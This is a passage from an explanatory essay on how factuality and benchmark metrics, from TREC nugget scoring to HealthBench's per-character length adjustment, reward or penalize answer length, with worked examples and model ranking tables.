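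How repetition affects the score depends on how the program separates claims. SAFE sometimes produced overlapping claims, such as that Longwood House is a museum and that it is one of the best museums, and Song and colleagues warn that such overlaps can distort the score. If a program counts a restated fact twice, the closing summary in the padded France answer could bring the answer's fact count closer to K.

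### Giving minor facts less credit

If a score weights every fact equally, writers have no reason to choose the important ones. TREC made an early attempt to solve this by dividing nuggets into vital and okay, but the division was too coarse. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003 and 41 of 64 in 2004. In 2005, the only vital nugget about the F-16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974, so any answer without that fact scored zero, whether it was concise or padded.

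Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine more people label the nuggets and weighted each nugget by the number of assessors who considered it vital. This reduced the number of questions with a median score of zero to 17 in 2003 and 23 in 2004. Dang and Lin (2007) found that the weights made scores more stable and better at separating systems when TREC used them in 2006. The weights also let minor facts count for more, since an okay nugget, which had earned only its allowance of 100 characters, could now earn some recall as well.

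*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A long answer about the number of planets can list all their names, omit the word "eight", and still score well on ordinary precision and recall. To test for this, the researchers had a model remove or falsify the most important fact in each of the answers to 6,733 questions. Removing it left FActScore almost unchanged, and falsifying it lowered the score by only about 5% to 7%.

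The VITAL metrics use a model to label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that are supported, and VITAL recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains. Two further measures flag any answer with at least one vital error or omission.

The labels also show that much of an ordinary answer is peripheral. For questions with a single answer, the unaltered responses contained an average of 22.4 claims, of which 4.3 were vital and 10.4 were less important. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the example in the paper asks for a paragraph. VITAL precision and recall exclude the less important claims, so padding an answer with them can't hide a serious error, but it doesn't lower the score either.

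Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use graded weights instead. They criticize a fixed K because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. Their program retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of reference facts. A model judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

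importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted recall = (importance of the facts covered) ÷ (importance of all reference facts)

Here α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Suppose both are 0.5, and the reference facts for the France question are the two kings (importance 1 each), the July Revolution (0.625) and the coronation (0.25). The concise answer, which omits only the coronation, has an unweighted recall of 0.75 and a weighted recall of 0.91. The padded answer scores 1.00 on both measures. Weighting reduces the gain from mentioning the coronation from 0.25 to 0.09, but mentioning it still raises recall. The gain would disappear only if the coronation had no weight or fell below the program's optional cutoff for the reference list.

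Any penalty for digressing has to come from precision, which Jafari and colleagues define as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. Precision can penalize true but irrelevant claims by accident. Documents about French kings probably don't mention the sewing machine, so a claim about it would count as unsupported. A claim about the coronation would probably pass because those documents are likely to mention it.

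The paper compared six older models, weighting all facts equally. On a set of factual prompts called LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% to 42.6%), but its precision was ten points lower (28.6% to 38.6%), so GPT-4o-mini had the better F1 score (36.8 to 30.4). Across the other models, answer length had no consistent relationship with precision or recall.

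### Nugget scoring and length limits today

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 for its track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes AutoNuggetizer, which uses language models to create the nuggets and check answers for them. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), the models appeared stricter than TREC's human assessors when deciding whether an answer contained a nugget.

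AutoNuggetizer keeps the labels "vital" and "okay", and also lets an answer be marked as partially supporting a nugget. As Wanner and colleagues explain, its scores combine these labels into measures of recall. Recall alone has no equivalent of the 2003 character allowance, so a longer answer can still contain more nuggets. An evaluation that relies on recall needs some other restraint on length.

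The simplest way to weigh facts against words is to set a fixed length limit. Recall then measures how many facts fit in a given space, as in the summarization contests that capped summaries at 100 words. One Click likewise set target lengths of 500 characters for desktop computers and 140 for phones.

A word limit affects only answers that would otherwise exceed it. If answers to the France question were limited to 100 words, the padded one could drop its 20-word closing summary and still mention the sewing machine, without losing recall. A 50-word limit would remove most of the padding. But at the concise answer's 14 words per reading, a question with six readings would need 84 words, so the same limit would cut necessary facts.

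In the One Click data, queries about celebrities had an average of 126.5 nuggets and plain questions had 5.6, even though the same target length applied to both. At that length, a system could leave out most of what was known about a celebrity and still have plenty of room for filler in its answer about the duties of a citizen.

The next table shows how each score treats the four kinds of extra text. The scores that penalize relevant but unneeded detail do so based on its length or position, and they penalize an equally long falsehood by the same amount.

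| Score | Repetition | True but irrelevant | Relevant but unneeded | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC F | Beyond the allowance | Beyond the allowance | Beyond the allowance, which grows if the detail is an okay nugget | Beyond the allowance, as length only |
| S-measure | Only before a nugget | Only before a nugget | Only before a nugget | Only before a nugget, as length only |
| S♯ | Yes, lightly | Yes, lightly | Yes, lightly | Yes, as length only |
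| FActScore | No | If a person labels it irrelevant or the source lacks it | No | Yes |
| F1@K | No, and it may earn credit below K | No, if a search confirms it | No, and it earns credit below K | Yes |
| VITAL precision and recall | No | No | No | Only in vital claims |
| Importance-weighted recall with precision | No | If the retrieved documents lack it | No, and it may earn a little credit | Yes |
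| Nugget recall with a length limit | Only if it displaces a nugget | Only if it displaces a nugget | Only if it displaces a nugget | Only if it displaces a nugget |

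## Correcting scores for length after grading

The TREC formula and its successors penalize length while scoring an answer. With a length adjustment, a judge first grades the answer as usual, and an evaluator then removes an estimate of how much length contributed to the score. This requires only the score and the answer's length, with no reference answer or list of claims. Length's contribution is hard to estimate because longer answers also tend to contain more of what the reader needs.

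### Predicting the result at equal length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A model judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the score is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) how easily length could change that rate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

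Their correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's choices from three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term captures how much better the model is than the baseline in general. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, but levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

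If the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.5 and the instruction term is zero, the log-odds are 0.7 and the win rate is 67%. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to 0.2 and the win rate to 55%.

With this correction, the concise and verbose versions of the baseline won 41.9% and 51.6% of comparisons, a much narrower range than before. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Voters may reward length too, so the higher correlation suggests only that the judge rewarded length more than they did. It provides little evidence about how long readers need answers to be.

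In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators applied a similar correction, called style control, to votes. Their ranking already came from a regression that estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. They added terms to the regression for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and made the adjusted ranking the default in 2025. The formatting terms matter because a preference for Markdown can look like a preference for length, as Soumik found with model judges.

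Both regressions use answers that models wrote as they normally would. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more, the length term can absorb part of that advantage, and the correction then removes that part.

### HealthBench's charge per character

OpenAI chose a simpler correction for HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026. The benchmark has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and it uses the same kind of weighted rubric as HealthBench. If s is an answer's rubric score, with full marks at 1, and ℓ is its length in characters, then

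adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate below that length. The length excludes any reasoning the model did before answering.

OpenAI estimated the rate by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how their scores changed with length, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests. The rate is therefore the number of points that an OpenAI model typically gains by writing more, whereas the penalty per character in the TREC formula is meant to represent how much a doctor minds reading more. A model set to write more should end with about the same adjusted score as before, while one that pads its answers without meeting any further criteria should lose points.

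The same document introduced adjusted scores for the original HealthBench and two of its variants, each with its own rate. The penalty per 500 characters is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard (a selection of difficult conversations), and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus (which uses only criteria that physicians agreed on). Models already score about 95 on HealthBench Consensus, so extra text can raise their scores only a little. The HealthBench rate is close to the average of 2.9 points per 500 characters in Med Evidence Bench's separate length test.

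For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on HealthBench Professional average 3,228 characters, or 1,228 above the 2,000-character mark. The 3.6-point penalty lowers the score from 64.1 to 60.5 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In another test of the same model, with a different grader, the score fell from 62.36 to 59.08. Under the same formula, that drop implies an average length of about 3,100 characters.

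The length penalty would break the tie on coverage between the two France answers in favor of the concise one. The padded answer is about 440 characters longer, counting spaces, so it would score 1.3 points lower at the Professional rate and 3.5 points lower at the Hard rate. At the Professional rate, the reply "Charles X" would gain less than half a point over the concise answer for its brevity but lose 50 points for omitting a king.

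### How adjustment changes the rankings

The next table follows OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, whose results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Characters | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2,904 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,222 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 |
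| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 2,645 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 3,400 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 2,275 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 3,308 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 1,760 | 68.2 | 64.7 | 3,185 |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the seven models and the lowest length-adjusted score. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on raw score and first after adjustment. The raw scores suggest that OpenAI's models have become worse at answering health questions since GPT-5, while the adjusted scores suggest they have improved slightly.

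The seven models rank in the same order on HealthBench Professional with or without the length correction. Its penalty rate is about half that of the original HealthBench, and the newer models' gains are much larger than any difference in the length penalty. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional over the original for tracking the best models, because it considers the original close to the point where score differences are mostly noise.

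Some of OpenAI's conclusions about progress depend on the length adjustment. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Hard, but GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score is lower, 31.1 to 33.8. It leads 33.1 to 31.5 only after the adjustment, because its answers are 538 characters shorter.

Correcting for length has also reversed rankings between models from different developers. KMed-31B, a medical model built on Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT, had the highest raw score on HealthBench Hard among the four models below but ranked third after the correction. All four answered without reasoning first, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers, so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

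| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

The differences imply that KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters on HealthBench Hard and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. The correction shrinks KMed-31B's lead over its base model from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5, whose answers average about 5,500 characters, leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the correction and trails it by 1.3 afterward.

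How much to trust such a reversal depends on how accurate the penalty rate for length is. Two models tie at the rate where the penalty on their difference in length equals their difference in raw score. The next table gives this rate for six pairs, listing the model with the higher raw score first. The adjustment reverses the order in every pair.

| Pair | Benchmark | Raw scores | Difference in characters | Points per 500 characters at which they tie | Rate applied |
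|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 | HealthBench | 64.2, 63.1 | 1,318 | 0.42 | 2.99 |
| KMed-31B and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard | 41.9, 38.6 | about 2,450 | 0.67 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Professional | 67.9, 62.4 | about 2,350 | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard | 33.8, 31.1 | 538 | 2.51 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench | 58.4, 55.6 | 549 | 2.55 | 2.99 |
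| GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra | HealthBench | 63.1, 56.9 | 1,144 | 2.71 | 2.99 |

The first two reversals would hold even if the rate were far off. The last would disappear if the true rate were 10% lower, and Claude Opus 5 would keep its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol if the rate were 20% lower. The system cards give the rates without margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether errors of that size are likely.

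### Removing deserved credit

A doctor who asks about a drug may need a warning that makes the answer longer. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers can be better when they add valuable information. When its models wrote more, they probably met more criteria partly by adding such information, and the estimated rate includes those gains. Subtracting points at that rate removes some credit that the answers deserved, along with any credit the grader gave to length itself. The correction would deduct as much for a sentence about the July Revolution as for an equally long one about the sewing machine.

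*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), which describes a system for answering clinicians' questions, raises this objection for medicine. Cruz and Rey-Blanco point out that a length penalty applies to references, caveats and warnings about a particular patient as much as to filler. They propose exempting references and supplementary material that help a reader check an answer. They also want clinicians to judge how quality changes with length, so that the correction doesn't depend on model graders alone. Both work for the company that makes the system, which has an interest in how the benchmark scores its answers, but the objection doesn't depend on their results.

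One reply is that the correction removes only the typical gain from writing more, so an answer that gains more than that from its extra length still scores higher. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 wrote 510 more characters per answer than GPT-5.4. The correction deducted 1.5 points for the extra length, but GPT-5.5's raw score was 5.3 points higher, and it still led by 3.7 points after adjustment.

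That reply works for comparing models but is less convincing when the adjustment is used to grade or train on individual answers. If a necessary warning takes 500 characters and earns 1 point out of 100 in the rubric, adding it would lower the adjusted score by 0.47, although a reader might be safer with it. The adjustment was designed to compare averages over hundreds of cases, where such losses and gains may largely offset each other.

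### One rate for every model and question

A single rate assumes that an extra 500 characters are worth the same on every question, but HealthBench's rates vary with difficulty. HealthBench Hard, which contains 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations, has a rate of 3.92, while the full set has a rate of 2.99. If the overall rate is roughly an average, the remaining conversations have a rate of about 2.8. The overall rate would then undercorrect scores on difficult questions and slightly overcorrect the rest.

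The rate also varies by model. On the short cases in Med Evidence Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost twice as much per character as Qwen3.8-Max, so an average rate would subtract too little from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score and too much from Qwen3.8-Max's. The HealthBench rates come only from OpenAI's models, so they may not fit a Claude model or KMed-31B. They may not fit another grader either, since a lenient grader could reward extra text more readily than a strict one. Length-controlled AlpacaEval avoids part of this problem by estimating a separate length effect for each model it evaluates.

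Estimating a separate rate for each model, though, would require running every new model at several verbosity settings, and a developer could influence its model's rate by choosing how the model behaves at those settings. A fixed public rate is easy to apply and hard to manipulate. OpenAI also publishes the raw score and average length next to each adjusted score, so readers who prefer another rate can recalculate the result.

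Assuming that scores rise with length in a straight line is another simplification. If gains shrink as they do in the simple coverage model, the first 500 characters of an answer should add far more to the score than the tenth 500. Answers from the MDIA system fit this pattern. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found an average score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The answers addressed different cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it supports the suggestion in *MDIA* that researchers test whether the effect levels off.

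When the penalty per character is constant and additional text brings diminishing gains, the corrected score rises with length until another 500 characters adds only as much as the penalty subtracts, and then it falls. The length at which this happens depends on the penalty rate and on how quickly a model runs out of useful things to add.

### Points for answers under 2,000 characters

The formula adds points to short answers even when they are short because they leave something out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on new versions of the models for ChatGPT, shows this gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters on HealthBench, and the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. Its lead over GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced for many users, grew from 1.2 points to 3.6 after the adjustment.

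OpenAI also describes the new version of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, as better than GPT-5.5 Instant on every health evaluation. For HealthBench, this is true only of the length-adjusted scores. Luna's raw score was 50.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant's was 50.9, but Luna's answers were 355 characters shorter, so its adjusted score was 1.9 points higher.

The 2,000-character mark does not affect such comparisons, because the formula equals the raw score minus a penalty for every character, plus a constant that is the same for all models. Moving the mark to 1,000 or 3,000 would shift every adjusted score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged, but changing the penalty per character could change the order. The mark matters only when someone compares an adjusted score with an unadjusted one, or when an average falls outside the range from 0 to 100 and the benchmark clips it to that range.

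The formula gives odd results at the extremes. An empty answer that earned no rubric points would receive 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, because it is 2,000 characters below the reference length. That is only 3 points less than Gemma-4-31B-IT's adjusted score. OpenAI measured its rate on real attempts to answer, so there is little reason to expect the linear adjustment to hold for an empty one.

The same problem appears with very long answers. While training a version of KMed-31B, its developers compared two ways of rewarding answers with a rubric. When the judge scored each criterion separately and added up the results, the model's raw score on HealthBench Hard was 56.19, but its adjusted score was only 3.82. Its answers must have averaged about 8,700 characters. The developers chose the other method, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark. With that method, the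 raw score was 50.50 and the adjusted score 31.94, with answers about half as long.

The choice was reasonable, since doubling the length of the answers added only 5.7 raw points. However, the formula ranks the longer answers below an empty one, even though they met more of the physicians' criteria than any other version in the comparison. A penalty that levelled off, like the length term in AlpacaEval, would avoid that result, but it would barely penalize the last few thousand characters of a bloated answer.

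### Writing to the penalty

Once a length penalty is public, developers can aim for the length that suits it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco did this with MDIA, which passes a clinician's question through a series of Gemini models that gather evidence, choose a specialist prompt, write an answer and check it. After studying the HealthBench Professional formula, they changed the writing and checking steps. They set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and told the models to remove filler, such as introductions and transitional phrases, but keep doses, thresholds, time limits and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

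The effect on the score depended on the grader:

| Version | Characters | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the length target | 4,383 | 61.66 | 67.71 |
| After the length target | 2,789 | 62.72 | 65.85 |

The GPT-5.4 score rose by 1.06 points, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute mainly to the smaller penalty. But cutting 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by 4.7 points, which by itself would have raised the score by the same amount. The score before adjustment must therefore have fallen by about 3.6 points, from 68.7 to 65.0, so the shorter answers apparently lost some content that the rubrics rewarded.

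*MDIA* presents the cut as harmless to content because the number of cases scoring zero fell from 83 to 80, but that count covers only complete failures. An answer could lose several useful details without scoring zero. The drop under Gemini points to lost content, although Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest that Gemini may penalize long answers less. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so both the small rise and the small fall could be partly noise.

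The penalty arguably worked as intended. The system's answers became 36% shorter and lost about 5% of their raw score, a trade that many busy clinicians might accept. That would have to be tested with clinicians, because neither grader can measure it. The penalty rate came from the behavior of OpenAI's models, so an answer tuned to it has the length that best suits those models' scores, which may differ from the length that best suits a doctor.

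To guard against tuning in its own tests, OpenAI leaves the details of the penalty out of the models' prompts. This rules out MDIA's direct approach, but a developer could still train a model toward the preferred length. OpenAI's answers on HealthBench did become much shorter, from an average of 4,222 characters with GPT-5.1 to 1,760 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4 already averaged 2,275, so most of the reduction came before April 2026, when OpenAI began to report adjusted scores in its system cards. The company may have used the measure internally before then, or it may have shortened answers because users preferred shorter ones.

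On HealthBench Professional, shorter answers explain little of the recent progress. GPT-6 Astra's raw score was 4.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its answers were also 43 characters shorter, which adds about 0.1 points when scores are corrected for length.
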